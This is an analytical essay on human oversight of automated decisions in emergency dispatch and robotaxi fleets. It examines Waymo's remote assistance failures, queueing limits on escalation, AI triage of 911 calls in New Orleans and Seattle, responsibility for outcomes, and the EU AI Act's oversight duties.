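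The problem seems to have continued after the recall. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

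Engineers can add a separate detector that measures how much an input differs from the training data. This should help with a damaged sensor or a strange road layout. It would probably help less with a woman who calls 911 and pretends to order a pizza, because her words are ordinary and only her reason for saying them is unusual.

### A school bus in Austin

Sometimes the system escalates the right question and the person answers it incorrectly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active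 signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The car had correctly stopped for the bus and flagged the case as hard. An assistant was free to help, and because the car was stationary, there was time to decide. But the assistant's error led the car to pass the bus illegally. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was until the bus moved off. Investigators have not yet determined why the assistant got it wrong. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

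One remedy is to require a further check only for the riskier answer. A "yes" that keeps the car stationary could take effect at once, while a "no" that sends it past children could require a second assistant to agree or the car's cameras to support it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance as advice that the car can use or reject, so this check would fit the existing design.

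Most escalations leave less time than a parked car has. The condition resembles the one for a veto, except that the system has already noticed the problem and the delay comes from waiting for a person:

*t*(wait) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*.

The network adds little delay compared with the time a person takes to respond. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a typical round trip takes half a second or less. At 65 miles an hour a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so if a handover takes that long, the car must either recognise a closed lane from almost 300 metres away or slow down while it waits. Escalation to somebody on the ground would be too slow to prevent a collision between aircraft.

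### How many operators are busy

The average number of operators busy with escalated calls is the number of calls per hour, multiplied by the share that the software escalates and the average time in hours that an operator spends on each escalated call. The figures below are invented.

| | Ordinary hour | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share escalated | 5% | 20% |
| Calls passed to people | 50 | 800 |
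| Time per escalated call | 4 min | 4 min |
| Operators busy on average | 3.3 | 53 |

If there are four times as many calls and each is four times as likely to need a person, operators have 16 times as much work. If the calls also took six minutes each because callers were frightened or lines were bad, 80 operators would be busy.

Even in the ordinary hour, four operators would not be enough, because calls arrive in bunches and vary in length. The standard queueing formula for such calls gives an average wait of about four minutes with four operators and about 13 seconds with six. The six operators would be idle nearly half the time, but most of that idle time is needed to keep the wait short.

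Six operators can finish 90 calls an hour. In the disaster, 800 an hour would arrive, so the queue would grow by 710 an hour. A caller who joined it at the end of the first hour would wait nearly eight hours. For the operators to keep up, the software could escalate only about 2% of calls, less than half the usual share, even though far more calls than usual would be hard.

Call volume and difficulty rise together because the same event causes both. An earthquake makes thousands of people call, many about problems unlike those in the training data, such as gas leaks, blocked roads and buildings that no longer match the map. It may also damage the phone network and sensors that the software relies on. A service that staffs for the escalation rate of an average month assumes that hard cases arrive independently of each other, but a single disaster can produce many at once.

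Deferral research has been slow to account for cases waiting in a queue for human review. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most studies pair one model with one human and learn the deferral rule in advance from stored data. Saketos and colleagues do model a queue, with penalties for a wrong answer, for a review and for each period a case waits. The best rule in their model escalates fewer cases as the queue grows.

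In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each period of waiting, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in any period. Without a queue, the system should escalate answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. Allowing for the wait lowers this threshold to about 69% in the final period, even if no cases are ahead. If seven cases are already waiting, the threshold falls to about 9%, so the system should act even on answers that are probably wrong.

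An emergency service would assign a much larger penalty to mistakes, so its thresholds would be higher. But the same uncomfortable pattern would remain, with the machine deciding harder cases without a person as the disaster gets worse. The model also assumes that the experts are always right, which makes escalation look better than it is.

Zhang and colleagues instead let the person's accuracy change with workload. In one of their examples, it starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, then falls towards 70% as the cases accumulate. Their gate tracks how many cases it has sent and reserves the person for those where help matters most. It beat earlier methods on four sets of images, and sharing the work between person and machine beat leaving it all to either. However, the people were simulated, and their errors did not depend on how difficult the image was. Real people tend to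 struggle with some of the same cases as the machine, so the benefit of sharing would probably be smaller.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in minor outages. This time the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

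Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to go out and retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

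The congestion also blocked the hotline for first responders, which the city used to report the problem to Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, so Waymo's shortage of staff took that dispatcher away from 911 during a blackout.

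Two months later, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,500 cars each sent one request at once, and each request took a minute to answer, 70 assistants would need about 21 minutes to clear the backlog, even if they handled no requests from other cities. KQED reported that the stalls lasted two minutes or more, and some must have lasted far longer. Waymo told city supervisors that it adjusts the number of assistants to demand but would not say how many it had added for surges.

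Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so freeing one might first require moving another. An assistant who answers each car's question separately can't plan that. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems fair, because each car's request for help was reasonable and the trouble came from 1,500 cars asking at once.

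Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively", which means they now request human help less often. This makes sense for dark signals, where the correct behaviour is well known and the cars had already made thousands of successful crossings. It helps much less in a disaster that presents a different problem, such as whether a cracked bridge is safe to cross.

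### Crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans nearly reverses ordinary escalation in its use of AI on some 911 calls. Fasold, who directs the city's 911 agency, says in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the agency uses the tool only when all call-takers are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The software then asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. It gives callers who say yes information about the response and passes those calling about something else to a person.

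Fasold published the statement in August 2026 after a newspaper headline announced that AI would replace people in answering the city's 911 calls. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that the newspaper corrected the story, but only after national outlets had picked it up. Government Technology's earlier article, *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, says that every call from within 200 metres of a live crash goes to the software, but doesn't mention that this happens only when call-takers are busy. The agency's description is more specific and is probably the better guide to current practice.

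The case for the tool is strong. Fasold says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings 20 or more calls. About a third of his call-taking posts were vacant when Carbyne, which makes the software, wrote its case study. Suppose 20 people call about one crash, each for a minute, and four call-takers are on duty. Someone who then calls about a heart attack waits about five minutes. If software handles the 20 calls, that caller waits only until the next call-taker is free.

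The design also handles recognition well. The software only has to recognise one easy kind of call and by default sends all others to a person, so it doesn't need to identify hard calls. A caller who stood near a crash and ordered a pizza would not have said yes to the question, so she should reach a call-taker. But the software takes over only when no call-taker is free, so the callers it passes on may still have to wait.

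A second injury at the same crash is harder for the software to handle. A driver might walk away from the wreck, sit down behind a wall 50 metres away and lose consciousness. If a passer-by finds him and calls 911, she would truthfully say yes when the software asks whether she is calling about the crash. The software may then tell her that help is already there, and the ambulance crew may leave without knowing about him. A car that catches fire ten minutes after the first report would cause the same problem.

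The first question identifies the event, but the dispatcher needs to know whether the caller has new information. The system could then ask whether anyone hurt or in danger might have gone unnoticed, and transfer the call to a person if the answer is yes or unclear. Some callers would say yes out of caution, so the service would save less time. This still seems worthwhile, because most people who drive past a wreck know nothing new and would say no.

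There is little published evidence of results. Fasold calls the tool a success in his statement but gives no figures. In the article that Government Technology carried, he estimates that it saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day. That is only a twelfth of the time needed to staff one post around the clock, though the saved time matters more if it comes when everyone is busy. His estimate doesn't measure how many callers had something new to report but hung up reassured. The agency could find out by having people listen to a sample of the recordings and compare them with what the crews found.

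The tool has been used in one real disaster, the January 2025 attack in which a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold said that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person, and that the incident was listed as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. A human call-taker might well have made the same mistake for as long. Oddly, the first calls about the attack reached software meant for crashes already on record. Either there was another known crash nearby or the conditions for sending calls to the AI were looser at the time.

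### When nobody answers

If the system escalates a case and nobody is free to take it, the system can wait, act cautiously or send help by default.

Waiting is the easiest option to build, but it can cause harm even when the system has not done anything wrong. A robotaxi can safely wait on an empty street. In San Francisco, though, waiting cars blocked fire crews, and KQED reports that a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. On a phone line, waiting usually means a queue or a recording. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, described a busy weekend in New Orleans, before Fasold became director, when many 911 calls went to a recorded message. A caller may collapse before anyone picks up and be unable to explain what is wrong.

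Acting cautiously means choosing a response that does little harm whatever the person's answer would have been. Examples include treating a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and parking at the kerb when the way there is clear. Cruise's software pulled a car over as a precaution and dragged a woman along the road, so the designer has to check that the response is safe in the cases that lead to escalation.

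Sending help by default makes sense for a medical call, since a needless ambulance usually does less harm than a missed emergency. Whether a service can do so depends on the load. Suppose the rule is to send an ambulance whenever an escalated call waits more than a minute. In the ordinary hour above, with six operators, this would add about four journeys. In the disaster it would send about 700 ambulances an hour, far more than most cities could supply, and the patients who most needed one would have to compete with everyone else for it.

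A service could vary the fallback by case. A suspected cardiac arrest could trigger an ambulance after a few seconds, a fall without obvious injury could wait in the queue, and a question about parking could get a text message. A free operator also needs to take the call where waiting would do the most harm, rather than the oldest one. Waymo told supervisors that it now ranks operational problems in a similar way. Both the fallback and the queue order depend on the software's estimate of how serious each call is, so a confident underestimate would also put the caller at the back of the queue.

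### One decision for the whole fleet

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes setting limits on autonomy for each task instead of for the whole system. It covers robots and other AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, transport and water, and describes four roles for people.

| Human role | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| None during operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
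| Supervises and can step in | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Must approve each action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Sets goals, limits and escalation thresholds | Crises and disaster recovery |

The choice of mode depends on how complex the task is, how much harm an error would do and how fast the response must be. A single system can use several modes at once or switch between them. For example, a power grid could disconnect a failing line by itself but need an engineer's approval to restore power to a district.

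The paper argues for giving people more control in a crisis because AI handles the kind of variation found in its training data, and crises go beyond it. It also accepts that stress and too much information make human judgement worse, and recommends that systems filter what operators see. It proposes a framework but does not test whether services that follow it do better.

For transport, Sharma and Pursiainen suggest light supervision in routine driving and either approval or command in emergencies. The San Francisco blackout is a good argument for command. Waymo's cars were in effect requesting approval at each junction, and the work of answering them grew with the number of cars, while a single order to pull over applied to all of them. If a manager had given that order in the first few minutes, far fewer cars would probably have stalled in traffic. New California rules also support command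 by letting local officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

A disaster is also easier to recognise than a single hard case, because it shows in the number of escalated calls and no operator has to interpret a strange remark. In the earlier example, software escalates about eight calls in ten ordinary minutes and about 133 in ten minutes of the disaster. A service could alert a manager to such a rise, and the manager would choose among plans people had prepared beforehand, such as calling in staff, changing the thresholds or switching to a different fallback.

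A general order still handles individual cases badly. "Pull over and park" is a sensible instruction for most of a fleet, but not for a car beside a fire station's doors or one whose passenger is having a stroke. Those cars would still need a person to handle them, and the order helps them mainly by reducing other requests enough that someone is free to respond.

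## Legal duties and responsibility for the outcome

A human dispatcher might be worth keeping even if she doesn't reduce errors, because somebody has to answer for a decision that goes wrong. A family may want to know why no ambulance came, and a court can question a dispatcher under oath but not a program. The value of this safeguard depends on how much of the decision the dispatcher made herself. Although the record names the dispatcher either way, one who asked about the patient's speech and ruled out a stroke can explain why she sent nobody, while one who accepted a prompt in two seconds can say only that she followed the software's suggestion.

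### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed when a system they could barely control fails. The operator shields the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was Three Mile Island, where a misleading light on the control panel contributed to the operators' mistake.

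Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, apply the idea to an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an Uber employee at the wheel. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and for about four seconds it classed her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, roughly the minimum time a person needs to react. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

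Uber settled with the woman's family within weeks, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. The driver was also partly to blame. She had been looking down during the last six seconds, and an attentive driver would probably have seen the woman in time to brake. But Uber had assigned her to watch a car that nearly always drove correctly, and people do that kind of job badly, as Mackworth's volunteers showed. If inattention is predictable, whoever designed the job shares responsibility for it.

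An emergency service could check whether it was blaming dispatchers for a failure of the system by giving the same bad prompt to ten of them in staged calls. If nine accepted it, disciplining the dispatcher who handled the real call would do little to prevent the same mistake.

### Clear blame and clear reasons

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that arrangements that make it easy to assign responsibility make decisions harder to explain, and vice versa. They describe the software as a program that can pause for a person to answer questions. The person's role depends on how many of those answers can change the result. If none can, she is only monitoring and can at most stop the program. If only one can, and it comes at the end, she makes the final decision. If many can along the way, the decision is a joint product of the person and the program.

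Suppose a woman calls about pain in her abdomen. In one design, the software analyzes the call and recommends that she speak to a nurse, and the dispatcher agrees. If she turns out to have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, it is clear who approved the recommendation, but not what information it was based on. In another design, the dispatcher answers a series of prompts about whether the pain was sudden, whether the patient could be pregnant and whether she feels faint, and the software revises its advice after each answer. The log then records how the advice was reached, but the fault could still lie in the dispatcher's second answer, in the weight the software gave to the third, or in both.

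This trade-off is probably weaker than Chiodo and colleagues suggest when they call it unavoidable. A service that stores every answer and the exact version of the software can rerun the call with one answer changed. If that change alone would have sent an ambulance, the answer affected the decision. Reruns won't always show how to divide the blame, because sometimes correcting either of two mistakes would have saved the patient. Courts already deal with the same problem when two people make a decision together.

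The paper draws a possible model from British asbestos cases, in which workers with a fatal cancer could not prove which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament reversed that rule for this cancer the same year, so a victim could claim the full sum from any one of the liable employers. Parliament's rule would suit emergency calls better, because a family could claim from the ambulance service without anyone first having to single out the dispatcher. The service could then argue with the software company over how much each should pay.

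The simpler design also makes it easy to blame the person who clicked "agree," even though that person may not be the one who could have prevented the error.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical help or decides who gets them first, and triages emergency patients. A listed system is exempt from these duties if it doesn't materially influence a decision. Software that only transcribes calls might be exempt, but software that advises a dispatcher on where to send the caller probably would not be.

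Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
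- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps to make a decision about them.

None of this requires a person to approve each response, so a veto design could comply. Chiodo and colleagues read "effectively" as ruling out a person who can only stop the system, and they want the law to push developers towards designs in which the system asks a person many questions along the way. That may be good advice for a credit application, but each question takes time, and a system that has seconds to prevent a collision can't wait for answers.

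Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' sepsis experiment could reject any dose, yet they would still have let some dangerous ones through. A developer could give its users everything Article 14 lists without knowing whether they would catch a larger share of errors than those physicians did.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

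European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects, and the restriction can apply even when a human has a nominal role. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally made the final decision. The same reasoning might extend to a dispatcher who almost always follows the system's recommendation, although lending is very different from emergency response.

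### Rules for American 911 centres

States, counties and cities run the 911 centres in the United States and set many of the rules. CISA's infographic on AI in call centres is guidance and is not legally binding. An APCO International working group is to write a best-practice standard, which would bind a centre only if a law or contract adopted it.

Existing legal duties apply whatever technology a centre uses. Federal law protects the privacy of medical records, and a service may be liable for negligence. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), Washington State's supreme court let a couple sue the city over its response to their 911 call about a heart attack, after responders first went to the wrong building. Anyone bringing a similar claim over a software prompt would still have to show that somebody had been careless, which would be difficult without a record of the prompt and what followed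 it.

### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's fire department did not disclose its use of AI on 911 calls for more than two years. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti has prompted dispatchers during live calls since December 2023. The software listens to every medical call and, when one seems minor, suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

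A Seattle dispatcher who wrongly follows a prompt misses an emergency, because she sends too little help or sends it too late, whereas a dispatcher who wrongly followed an alert in the Copenhagen trial sent too much help.

Transferring a call to the nurse line also removes the deadline for an ambulance. In 2022 the department changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards, and the city stopped tracking them. The council did not formally review the change, according to Beekman in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*. AMR incurred $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances that year, according to Steen (2026) in *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*.

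Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after being transferred to the nurse line, although she called 911 back several times. Her estate alleged in a lawsuit that she died without receiving care. The city and AMR denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she had died, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. The live prompts began only after her death, so they played no part. Her case is a warning that a wrong transfer can harm a patient, and that a response handled entirely by people can easily lose track of one.

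The council's public safety committee questioned the department on 8 September 2026. Fire chief Harold Scoggins said that the decision to transfer a caller "still rests with the dispatcher" (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). But KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a gap in tracking the transferred calls. Steen quotes a presenter who said of a call after transfer, "It's gone," and puts the number of transferred calls at about 9,000.

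The dispatchers still seem to use their own judgement rather than just follow the prompts. The department doesn't penalise them for ignoring prompts. Beekman reports that the department's medical director had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but this did not happen. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, less than the 50% in a Corti news release. If the prompts caused the whole increase, about a quarter of the callers transferred afterwards would previously have stayed with the city's own service. The city can't say how many of them had an emergency, because it doesn't know how long they waited or what became of them.

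The department has good reasons for wanting the nurse line. It has few vehicles, calls are rising rapidly, and an ambulance collecting someone with a minor problem isn't available for a cardiac arrest. Presenters at the hearing said response times appeared to have improved, but removing slow cases from the statistics would also lower the average. If 80 ambulances arrive in eight minutes and 20 take twenty minutes, the average is 10.4 minutes. Moving those 20 patients to an untracked line cuts the average to eight, even if no ambulance arrives any sooner.

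Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, wants the city to track how long patients wait for ambulances ordered by nurses and to consider time limits. Some other cities have kept such limits, and some upgrade a delayed response automatically. Seattle would need AMR's agreement, because the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins said the city had not yet asked.

### The warning from 2019

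A technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department in 2019 that using AI on medical calls could be unfair to some callers. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently almost nothing was done about them, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

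The memo described a risk, and the department has not released figures that would show whether callers have been harmed. Dispatchers are unlikely to notice such a bias themselves. Suppose the software wrongly suggests the nurse line for 4% of callers with a strong accent and 2% of other callers. A dispatcher who takes 50 calls a month from people with strong accents would see two wrong prompts a month instead of one. Across 5,000 such calls, the city would find about 200 wrong prompts instead of 100, but only if it had recorded them.

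Seattle has reviewed other Fire Department technology more carefully than the AI prompts. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined the dispatch software that recommends which vehicles to send, whereas Beekman found that the city had not assessed the AI prompts under its surveillance ordinance. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews are to tell patients about it beforehand where they can and leave it off if a patient objects, but 911 callers are not told about the AI prompts or given a chance to refuse them.

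The EU's rules would require a service like Seattle's to tell callers about the prompts and keep the software's logs. It is less clear whether they would require anyone to record how long the ambulances took, since the delay comes after the software has been used.

### Does oversight make a bad system respectable?

In a 2022 article on 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people mostly can't do what such policies require. In his view, the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency that would otherwise have to defend its software can point to the person who has the final say. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

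Seattle fits part of this argument. After the chief's assurance about dispatchers, Councilmember Rob Saka stressed the importance of keeping humans in the loop, but nobody at the hearing had figures on how many bad prompts the dispatchers caught. The software may be working well, and the University of Washington is evaluating it, but the department used it on live calls for more than two years before the public could ask about it.

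One argument for oversight is that a named decision-maker gives the public someone to question, even if she catches few errors. A dispatcher can describe what she heard on a particular call and why she transferred it, but only if she had reasons of her own. The chief and his staff answered the council's questions, and the council could have questioned them just as easily if the software had been transferring callers by itself.

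The reply is therefore a better argument for making a named official responsible for the whole system than for involving a person in every decision. An official can change the contract or switch off the prompts, which a dispatcher can't do, so holding the official responsible is more likely to get the problem fixed.

Green's demand for evidence in advance means that patients wait longer for software that would have helped them. Copenhagen's trial suggests that the harm from this delay can be modest, because the service gathered its evidence on real calls while dispatchers kept making the decisions.

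### Records that would show whether oversight works

A count of overrides is of very little use on its own. In a hypothetical example, software recommends the nurse line for 1,000 callers, and clinicians later determine which of them needed an ambulance quickly.

| | Nurse line was safe | Needed an ambulance quickly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher followed the prompt | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Dispatcher overrode it | 150 | 50 | 200 |
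| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

A service that recorded only the dispatchers' choices would know that they overrode 20% of the prompts, but that figure would be the same whether they caught all 90 dangerous prompts or none. If the service also records outcomes, it can tell that they caught 56% of the dangerous prompts and overrode 16% of the safe ones. The overrides do more good than harm if missing an urgent patient is more than three times as bad as rushing an ambulance to someone who could have waited.

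To fill in such a table and find out why it looks as it does, a service would need to record:

- each prompt, with its time and the version of the software, and the calls that produced no prompt;
- the dispatcher's decision, how long she took and her reason for any override;
- the time until help arrived and the patient's condition at that point;
- later calls from the same patient, hospital admissions and deaths;
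- the caller's language and any disability that affects speech, where known;
- staffing levels and software failures at the time.

Clinicians should judge a random sample of all calls, including those without a prompt, without knowing what the software or the dispatcher chose. Repeat calls are an easy warning sign to track and can be spotted without a clinician. A rule that alerted a supervisor whenever a transferred patient called 911 again would have flagged Hogan the first time she called back.

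These records would show how well dispatchers judge the prompts, but not how the prompts affect their judgement. To measure that effect, Seattle could hide a random half of the prompts, as Copenhagen did with its alerts, and compare what happened to the patients. Much of the information would have to come from AMR, which Scoggins said was responsible for tracking the transferred calls. Patient records are not open to the public, so the city would also have to publish the totals for outsiders to check.
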